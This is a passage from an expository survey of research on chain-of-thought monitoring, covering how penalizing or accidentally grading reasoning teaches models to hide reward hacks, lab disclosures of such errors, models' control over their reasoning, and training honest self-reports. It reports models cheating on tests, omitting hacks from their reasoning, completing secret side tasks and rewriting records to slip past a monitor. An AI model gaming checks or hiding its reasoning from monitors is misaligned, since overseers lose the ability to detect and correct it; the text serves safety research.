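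An invented example shows why this can look like success at first. Suppose honest attempts receive an average reward of 0.3, because the model can solve 30% of the problems. Cheating receives an average of 0.05 when the model states it in its reasoning, because the monitor catches nearly every case, and 0.8 when the model doesn't state it. At the start, 60% of attempts are honest, 39% are stated cheating and 1% are unstated cheating. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by $e^{\text{reward}}$, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

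| Round | Honest | Stated cheating | Unstated cheating | All cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 40% |
| 4 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 27% |
| 8 | 50% | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| 12 | 13% | 0.4% | 87% | 87% |

For the first few rounds, stated cheating disappears faster than unstated cheating grows, because unstated cheating is still rare. A developer who stopped at round 4 would have a better model. After that, total cheating rises again, while the cheating that a monitor can detect keeps falling, from 18% to 4% to almost nothing. A real model also gets better at honest solutions during training, which the example leaves out. That improvement probably helped keep OpenAI's penalized model below the baseline.

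Baker and colleagues could identify the turning point because they had an independent measure of cheating. A developer with such a measure for every task could stop in time and keep the gains. Most tasks have no such measure, which is why developers want a monitor.

In the two-cost model, leaving out a sentence is an easy cosmetic change, whereas solving a hard programming problem is a difficult real one. Leaving out the sentence is especially easy when the hack is as simple as changing a test, because the AI can do that without a written plan. Showing the monitor the code edits as well would make the cosmetic change harder.

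### What OpenAI recommended

OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong training pressure directly to the reasoning of their most capable models. It urged extreme caution even with light pressure, because developers would struggle to tell when the reasoning had stopped being informative. OpenAI has since committed to following this advice, though AI companies have accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs.

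The advice has drawbacks. A developer who wants to show users the reasoning has to keep it within the rules for published text, because it may contain dangerous information that the final answer withholds. OpenAI suggests having a separate model write a summary for users instead. Longer reasoning is also more expensive to run, but penalizing length could lead the model to do more of its reasoning in its activations, where a monitor cannot read it. Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the performance or money that a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable.

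The experiment's result complicates an older argument for rewarding a model's reasoning steps as well as its answers. A model rewarded only for its answers can reach them by bad reasoning, so many researchers considered it safer to reward the steps too. The research organization Ought called this approach "safety by construction". Including a monitor's score of the reasoning in the reward is one way to do this, and in this experiment it made the reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues leave open whether scoring only part of the chain of thought could avoid the problem.

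Pressures weaker than a penalty might have a similar effect. OpenAI's engineers used the monitor's reports to decide which flaws in the training tasks to fix. Hacks that the monitor missed were still rewarded, so training could gradually have favoured them. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this when they published.

### When only the output is scored

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward does not fully protect it from obfuscation. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on text puzzles and penalized certain content only in its final output.

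In one puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to predict whether a new object would. The researchers penalized the word "detector" in the explanation that came with the answer. The word became rarer in the chain of thought too, and in some runs it disappeared.

Another task tested whether the reasoning would still mention cheating. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of numbers and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had altered the stored answer, so an honest solution always failed. The model could pass only by reading the stored answer or changing the program. When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning as well. The model kept reading the answer from a variable with that name and passed just as often.

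Tomek Korbak commented that training against a single phrase might simply make one word less likely everywhere, which would not work for more complicated kinds of obfuscation. But lukemarks and colleagues also ran a version in which another language model judged whether the output discussed reading the checking program. Such discussion also became less common in the chain of thought, which the judge never scored during training.

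In that version the pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. The model could pass this task only by cheating, so the drop could mean that it actually cheated less. Rohin Shah suggested this in another comment, but also suggested that a model trained this way might just be less capable. A run four times as long makes both explanations less convincing. Its pass rate was 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs, and the model's reasoning mentioned the checking program even less.

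Shah also listed reasons not to generalize from the experiment. The cheating needed little or no reasoning, the model trained on a single task, and the penalized explanation was almost a form of reasoning itself. However, Anwar and colleagues cite later work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which obfuscation learned from scoring outputs carried over to new tasks.

To explain these results, lukemarks and colleagues propose the same two causes as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. In parametric spillover, the model learns to write safe-looking outputs, and this spreads to its reasoning because the two share parameters. In conditional spillover, a penalty on the output lowers the reward $R$, which also multiplies the reasoning term in the REINFORCE formula.

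Their remedy for parametric spillover is to use one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output. In the detector puzzle, this sometimes preserved the word in the reasoning, but the results varied widely. In five of ten runs on the island task, it made the phrase "ground truth" more common than in the ordinary penalized runs.

Separate parameters can't remove conditional spillover if the reasoning model's reward still includes the penalty on the output. Based on the formula, one possible remedy is to leave the output penalty out of the reward that multiplies the reasoning term, but lukemarks and colleagues did not test this or any other remedy. Korbak suggested using separate vocabularies for reasoning and output, so that a change in one would affect the other less.

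### How far models can control their reasoning

A model might also change its reasoning when asked, without new training. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured this ability in 13 models. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

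No model followed the instruction in more than 15.4% of its chains of thought, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score only slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher.

Control weakened with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by a factor of more than ten. OpenAI did not know why. One possibility is that the training rewarded any reasoning that produced correct answers, whether or not it followed instructions about style.

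This was encouraging for monitoring, since a model that can't avoid a word on request probably can't disguise a plan unprompted either. It is also consistent with the penalty experiment, where the reward favoured attempts with unsuspicious text, so the model did not have to follow an instruction about its reasoning. OpenAI therefore warned that direct pressure on the chain of thought could still make it less informative, even in a model with poor control over it.

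Newer models have much more control over their chains of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them. Two earlier models did so much less often: GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%. Control still declined considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

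*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase control. The OLMo result therefore looks less reassuring too, since it may reflect that particular training run, which used only mathematics.

Training unrelated to monitoring can also make models disclose less. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of various characters lowered its monitorability score from 0.94 to 0.68, even without an instruction to hide anything.

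Models are still easier to monitor on tasks they can't do without writing out their reasoning, but the range of such tasks is shrinking. The AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Sol solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra solves half of those that take 30.9 minutes. Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included some of the problems.

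## Training runs that graded reasoning by accident

In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally let graders read models' written reasoning. This mistake is easy to make because the grader, which may be a short program or another language model, receives a record of each attempt. If nobody removes the chain of thought from that record first, the reward may come to depend on it.

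OpenAI's 2025 experiment showed that deliberately penalizing suspect reasoning can teach a model to cheat without mentioning it. The accidental pressure was usually much weaker. Many of the graders were meant to score something else, and the reasoning may not have affected their scores. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the reasoning was included in the graders' input in only a small share of the training.

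### Google's two runs

The clearest evidence of harm is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google re-examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the reasoning too. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related wording became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

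Suppose training began with 100 hacks, 11 silent and 89 openly discussed. If the total rose to 126, about 46 would be silent at the end and 80 openly discussed. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only 10%. That 10% drop is hard to reconcile with a 61% fall in the wording.

The model may have used fewer such words each time it discussed a hack. Some of these words may have come from attempts without a hack, such as when it reminded itself not to copy the expected answer. Or the measures may count different events, since a feature that suggests hacking can appear in an honest solution. If the 61% were the fall in openly discussed hacks, the total would have dropped by almost half.

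| Hacks (rounded) | Start | End, if all hacks rose 26% | End, if openly discussed hacks fell 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 11 | 46 | 20 |
| Openly discussed | 89 | 80 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 126 | 54 |

Silent hacks increase in both cases, so the evidence that the model disclosed less is firmer than the evidence that it cheated more.

Google also had a comparable run from after it removed the grader's access to the reasoning, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This makes it less likely that such talk became rarer in the first run for reasons unrelated to the grader seeing the reasoning. For example, a model that has used the same hack thousands of times might stop discussing it, and Yan and Hewitt found that models left most hacks unmentioned even when no reward scored the reasoning.

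This is still only one pair of runs, and the two may have differed in other ways because Google analyzed a run it already had. The comparison also concerns what the model wrote. Hacking often increases during training anyway, as it did in OpenAI's run without a penalty, so the 26% rise could be smaller than what Google would have seen with the reasoning hidden.

Anyone tracking only the wording would have thought the problem was going away. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

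Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, could control its chain of thought better than any current model. Nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. Nothing links that ability to accidental grading, though a model that can easily keep a subject out of its reasoning is more likely to produce hacks that its reasoning doesn't mention, which such grading favours.

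### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected customers that April. A technical error had let the reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts at training tasks. The affected tasks were graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

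The 8% is the share of episodes in which the reward could have depended on the reasoning. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would ignore the reasoning. In some cases, however, the reward code included preference models, which predict how much people will like a response, and these might well give a lower score to reasoning that reads badly. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

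Anthropic's tests provide only indirect evidence. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without making it obvious. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, while earlier models succeeded in roughly none. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's control over its reasoning. The accidental grading may not be the cause, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and the same error had affected Opus 4.6.

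Another test replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase. The model solved mathematics problems just as well, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording. The test would not detect omissions, because if the original reasoning leaves out a motive, the paraphrase will too.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, lists them in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. Redwood draws on a pilot risk report from October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) for the Opus 4 case.

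In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its published assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, saying it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The practice then failed for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing for some time, so a company's stated policy is weak evidence of what its training code does. Anthropic's April 2026 report does not name Opus 4.5 among the affected models. Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 risk report, in a section that thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists as "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

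Redwood Research was more worried about Anthropic's procedures than about these models. Anthropic's safety case did not rest heavily on readable reasoning. Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of how it reasons, and relies on the weaker claim that if the text never mentions something, the model probably isn't using the text to reason about it step by step. But a similar mistake could contaminate a safety test that Anthropic does rely on. Anthropic says this standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

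### How to find the error

Redwood Research suggests that someone could have found the 8% error by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of the examples include the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is

$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.0002.$$

The earlier error in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to find by reading samples. If it affected one sample in 10,000, a reviewer who read 100 would have had about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would have had to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

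A second method is to take a finished attempt, change only the chain of thought, and grade it again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward. A program can run this check on huge numbers of attempts. Unlike reading the examples, the check can also distinguish graders that use the reasoning from those that only receive it.

Redwood, which is outside Anthropic, guesses that a reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Redwood describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

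### OpenAI's investigation

In the same essay, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake in earlier training runs, which it discovered using a system it had built to detect graded reasoning automatically. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings, which a Redwood staff member assessed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

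The graders were language models that read and scored attempts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, and gave three kinds of evidence.

OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards. It also measured monitorability during the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also tested how much graded reasoning it takes to change properties of a chain of thought, such as how confident it sounds. The properties did not change substantially, although all but one of the experiments graded the reasoning in more attempts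 than the accident had affected in any released model.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements, which averages can easily miss.

Suppose the model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The average reward would hardly change. The reviewer thinks that two graders without access to the reasoning could disagree on 3% of attempts just because their prompts differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison might miss even a 1% effect. The monitorability score would also stay the same, because the rest of the reasoning would be unaffected. But whenever the model mentioned the goal, the penalty would be as strong as a deliberate one, and the model could learn to stop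 mentioning it.

These attempts would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. The penalty would still have covered about 150 million tokens if the whole training run involved ten trillion, as the reviewer estimates it may have. Redwood Research gives a proportion ten times higher, which would be right if the model mentioned the goal in 1% of the affected attempts rather than 0.1%.

The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed statements of this kind. If it had, developers could probably still see a harmful action in the model's reasoning while the model was carrying it out, but they would lose the earlier warning that the model had such goals.

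The case is more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI, partly because some of the evidence is missing. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that the scenario above was unlikely but could not share their reasons, and the company keeps the total amount of reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer found the argument very reasonable if the missing information supports it, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

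### How much weak pressure is enough

Nobody knows how much accidental grading it takes to make a chain of thought less informative. The formula for reinforcement learning suggests a starting point. Suppose the reward is $R_{\text{task}} + \varepsilon R_{\text{text}}$, where $R_{\text{text}}$ depends on how the reasoning reads and $\varepsilon$ is small. The part of the average update that changes the reasoning is then

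$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}\nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x)\big] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{text}}\nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x)\big].$$

The second term is $\varepsilon$ times the update from a grader that scores only the text. Training on $N$ attempts with this weak pressure should therefore change the reasoning about as much as training on $\varepsilon N$ attempts at full strength. If $\varepsilon$ is one ten-thousandth, a billion attempts should have about the same effect as 100,000 at full strength.

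The reviewer makes the same assumption. It holds for the simplest algorithms with small steps, but the reviewer knows of no strong evidence about whether it holds in practice. If it does, a tiny $\varepsilon$ is reassuring only when $N$ is not enormous. The reviewer thinks that, even after adjusting for how weak the pressure was, GPT-5.4 Thinking might have received more of it than the models in almost any published study of how fast such training damages monitorability.

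The assumption could also understate the problem. Some algorithms, including the widely used GRPO, compare several attempts at the same problem and divide the differences in reward by their typical size. If every attempt passes the tests, the only differences may come from how the grader reacted to the text, and the division makes them affect training as much as the difference between passing and failing would.

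The result also depends on how often the model already leaves things out. In the earlier invented example, each round of training multiplied each kind of attempt's share by $e^{\text{reward}}$. If silent hacks earn $d$ more reward than openly discussed ones, the ratio of silent to open hacks after $n$ rounds is $e^{dn}$ times its starting value. In Google's run that ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.57, or about 4.5 times, which requires $dn = \ln 4.5 \approx 1.5$.

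| Silent share of hacks at the start | Reward gap $d$ | Rounds to reach 36.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 11.2% | 0.005 | 300 |
| One in a million | 0.5 | 27 |
| One in a million | 0.005 | 2,700 |

A habit takes a hundred times as long to spread when the pressure is a hundred times weaker. Starting from one in a million takes only about nine times as long as starting from 11.2%, so a habit too rare for anyone to notice can still spread in a long training run. This calculation leaves out that a real model can also carry a habit from one kind of task to another.

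*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a similar relationship using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which predicts how the average level of a trait changes from how strongly the trait correlates with reproductive success, or here with reward. The researchers constructed a trait that correlated with good answers but that the reward did not score, then varied how common it was and how strongly it correlated with quality. The equation's predictions closely matched how the trait changed during training. A trait that never appeared could not spread, however closely it was tied to reward.

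Developers would have to know how their graders react to rare statements to apply this to an accident, and OpenAI's averages do not show that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help separate the effects of accidental grading from those of the rest of a training run.

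One of Anthropic's tests shows how much repetition can matter. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks to make them harder for its training monitor to notice. After a single rewrite, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. The model was deliberately disguising the hacks and had detailed feedback, so each attempt involved far more pressure than a grader that happens to see the reasoning would apply. Anthropic does not train its models against this monitor.

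Accidental grading may not be the main threat to readable reasoning. The reviewer thinks spillover from scoring outputs and training on text written by earlier models could easily matter more. Redwood Research also guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, mainly because they don't sharply distinguish their reasoning from their output, and only secondarily because of the accidents.

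Training on earlier models' text also makes the damage harder to measure. Anthropic reports that early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Repeating the latest training run without the error would not remove this earlier influence, so comparing the two versions could miss an effect that they share.

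## Training models to report accurately on their own decisions

OpenAI's 2025 penalty fell on reasoning that looked suspect to a monitor. A developer who already knows something about how a model decides can score its explanation against that fact instead. If a model has learned to dislike large apartments, the accurate report is that it dislikes them, however odd that looks to a reader. In outline, the training loss is

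$$L = -\log p(\text{measured fact} \mid \text{question about the model}),$$

which is small when the model gives the true answer a high probability. The difficulty is getting the facts. Researchers have instilled them through earlier training, or measured them by intervening on the input or the activations.

### Preferences with known weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained known preferences into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They assigned each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo and Thor shopping for a refrigerator, five random weights between −100 and 100. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The training data included the options and the choices but not the weights.

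Each character picks the option with the higher total $\sum_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the attribute's value, rescaled so that its range runs from 0 to 1. If condos range from 800 to 1,800 square feet, a 1,600-square-foot condo has a value of 0.8. Here is one choice with invented numbers.

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B | A's points | B's points |
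|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −48 | −24 |
| Ceiling height | 100 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30 | 60 |
| Walkability | 20 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10 | 14 |
| Natural light | −40 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −36 | −20 |
| Quiet | 80 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 32 | 16 |
| Total | | | | −12 | 46 |

Macbeth chooses B. Suppose a model that chooses this way reports weights of 80, 40, 50, 70 and 60. The report is plausible because most buyers like space and light, but its correlation with the true weights is −0.85. A report of −20, 70, 60, 10 and 30 looks stranger but has a correlation of 0.81.

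A model may not learn exactly the weights behind its training examples, so Plunkett and colleagues also measured the weights it actually used. They gave each model 50 new choices per character and fitted

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i v_i d_i}},$$

where $d_i$ is A's value on attribute $i$ minus B's, and the $v_i$ are the weights that best account for the choices. These measured weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

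In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to consider a choice and state only its weights, so it could not infer them from its earlier decisions. Before any training on reports, the reported weights correlated with the measured ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, so common sense explains little of the accuracy.

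### Training the reports

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to state the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. They also tested the models on 100 new characters making new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had not been trained on these characters, so they had to rely on their own assumptions about what each would like.

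| Correlation of reported with measured weights | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences instilled by training | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own assumptions about new characters | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The training examples used the intended weights as the correct answers, but the models' choices followed slightly different weights. So a model that reported the intended weights perfectly would have scored only 0.84 or 0.87. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result in comparable studies of people is about 0.80.

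The second row shows that the benefit extended to preferences nobody had instilled. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because those preferences come largely from common sense, so an outsider could guess many of them. Some of the gain may also come from practice at turning a vague preference into a number.

It is less clear whether the decisions changed. Report training adjusts the same parameters that produce the choices, so it could have changed both the reports and the choices. Plunkett and colleagues describe the models' own preferences as unchanged by fine-tuning, but they report no direct comparison of choices before and after the report training. This would be easy to test by repeating the same decisions afterwards and fitting the weights again. The training examples did not include the weights of the characters in the test half, so they could not have pulled those characters'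 choices directly towards the right answers. Most likely, the training improved the models' reports without changing their decisions, which would be a welcome result.

### A copy of the model against a different model

Preference weights summarize a model's choices without describing its internal steps. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used facts closer to the computation. In one experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one answer, then removed the hint and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In another, as the model read "Paris is the capital of", they replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether its answer changed from France to, say, Italy.

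They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results, and trained a different model on the same facts. The table shows how often each model's predictions were exactly right.

| Model explained | Change | Trained copy | Different model, trained | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hint removed | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hint removed | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |
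| Qwen3-8B | Activations replaced | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activations replaced | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |

Each model's own copy explained it best. Without training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change only 8.6% of the time if the hint were removed, but it changed on about two thirds of the test questions.

The copy's advantage seems to come from having internals similar to those of the model it explains, and other models can share that similarity. In a third task, the explainers described what kind of text activates a given direction inside Llama-3.1-8B. The model's trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100, two close relatives scored 77.0 and 77.1, and Qwen scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two models' activations. For Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored higher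 (57.1) than the model's own copy (43.5).

When the researchers withheld the replacement activations from Qwen's copy, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above the 54.1% that Llama reached with the activations. Most of what the copy needed was therefore in the text of the question. A copy can work out what the original would say by starting to answer the question itself. Plunkett and colleagues mention the same possibility for an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024), in which models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. Such self-simulation helps a model predict its own behaviour better than other models can, but it doesn't show why the model behaves that way.

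Li and colleagues trained only the copy, so the original's behaviour could not change. But training makes the copy slightly different from the model it describes. The reference facts can also be wrong, particularly the descriptions of directions, which another language model wrote. In a sample of 100 of the copy's descriptions that scored zero, just over a quarter were the copy's own errors, while over 40% scored zero because the reference descriptions were vague or wrong.

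### Predicting from outside

A model could learn to report accurately by predicting its behaviour as an outsider would, from the input and general knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that this could explain some earlier evidence of introspection in models that hadn't been trained to report on themselves. In the earlier experiments, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' word representations from before the model had processed them, and these did at least as well as the model. When the labels came from a direction in the activations with no link to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common label.

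The researchers also found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often detected when a concept had been added to their activations. But the models also reported tampering when the researchers left the activations unchanged and only wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Even when given a separate option for prompt manipulation, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

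This objection has less force against the preference experiment, because the model cannot guess random weights from the input. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment's controls are strong. They still worry, as do Plunkett and colleagues, that in learning to choose like Macbeth the model may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes large condos", which it later retrieves without examining how it chooses. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a simple example of reports arising this way. After Qwen3-8B was trained on 500 questions to begin its answers with arbitrary words, it could say what its first word would be, although it had never practised that question. The paper attributes this to an association between the prompts and the words.

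Even if a stored fact is accurate, the model's report would become false if later training changed how the model chooses for Macbeth without changing that fact. The dispute is therefore about whether the model's choice and its report draw on the same internal information.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this shared source. They repeated the preference training on Qwen3 models, without any training on reports. In the 32-billion-parameter version, accurate reporting emerged well after accurate choosing. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

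The researchers removed the training's effect layer by layer and found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by the later stage. They suspect that the model can put a preference into words only if the preference is stored early enough for its existing language machinery to use. In a 14-billion-parameter version that otherwise reported badly, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate.

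For a more direct test, the researchers added a small set of trainable parameters to the early-stage and late-stage models and taught each model a new character, repeating this for 32 pairs. They then scored how much each added parameter contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the similarity between the two tasks averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. As a check, they switched on only the parts most important for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect.

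This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the decisions they describe, but the scores varied too widely to establish this for any single model. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the accurate reporters would score below 0.18, and about one in six of the inaccurate reporters would score above it. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model that reaches the right answer through a process unrelated to its decision.

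Developers can also train a model's reports to depend causally on the internal signals they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes altering an internal signal during training, so that a model has to follow the signal itself to report it correctly. This made reports depend more on the signal, and the improvement carried over to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

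### Admitting the influence of a cue

The most useful reports would be about behaviour that developers want to catch. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues pointing to wrong answers, such as a note saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. To measure a cue's influence, they moved it to another option and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

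Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers collected cases in which a cue had changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention it. Another model edited the reasoning to state that the cue had influenced the answer, and the researchers trained Llama on the edited text. For cases where the cue had made no difference, they used reasoning that didn't mention it. This training covered two kinds of cue. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for following seven kinds, including those two, without scoring its reasoning about them.

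The researchers compared this model with one given no preparation and one trained to ignore cues. The results are averages over the five kinds of cue that the preparation left out.

| Preparation | Admits influence, before reinforcement learning | Admits influence, after | Follows cue, after | Follows cue without admitting it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | Over 99% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | Over 99% | 99% |
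| Trained to admit influence | 43% | 94% | Over 99% | 6% |

The last column shows the share of all answers that follow a cue without admitting it. Admission training cut this from 88% to 6% entirely by changing what the model reported, since all three models followed the cues almost every time. Training the model to ignore cues worked better at first, but reinforcement learning undid it by rewarding answers that followed cues. Admitting to following a cue did not reduce the reward.

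The rise from 43% to 94% happened even though nobody rewarded admissions. Turpin and colleagues suggest that their training made it easier for the model to learn to exploit a cue by reasoning about it openly. Reasoning that states the cue probably leads more reliably to the rewarded answer, so this may be the same spillover, in the opposite direction, as in the experiments with penalized words.

The 94% may overstate how well the model reports on itself. By the end it followed nearly every cue, so a habit of always admitting influence would have looked accurate. Turpin and colleagues therefore checked earlier stages, when some answers did not depend on the cue. They averaged how often the model admitted influence when the cue had influenced its answer and how often it did not admit influence when the cue had not. A model that always or never admits influence would score 50%. The score was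 68% before reinforcement learning, peaked at 77% and later fell to 57% as the model began admitting influence almost every time. The admissions also became less informative, and the model often said only that there was a hint.

In a separate run, the researchers left three kinds of cue out of the reinforcement learning. The model followed these cues without reporting it in 15% of answers, compared with 63% and 66% for the other two models. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, training a model to write about exploits might lead it to find ones it would otherwise have missed.

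### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model admits its failures in a report separate from its answer. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, a system message asked it to list the instructions the answer should have followed, judge whether it had followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A second model scored this confession for honesty and completeness. The score was used only to train the confession, and an admission could not reduce the reward for the answer.

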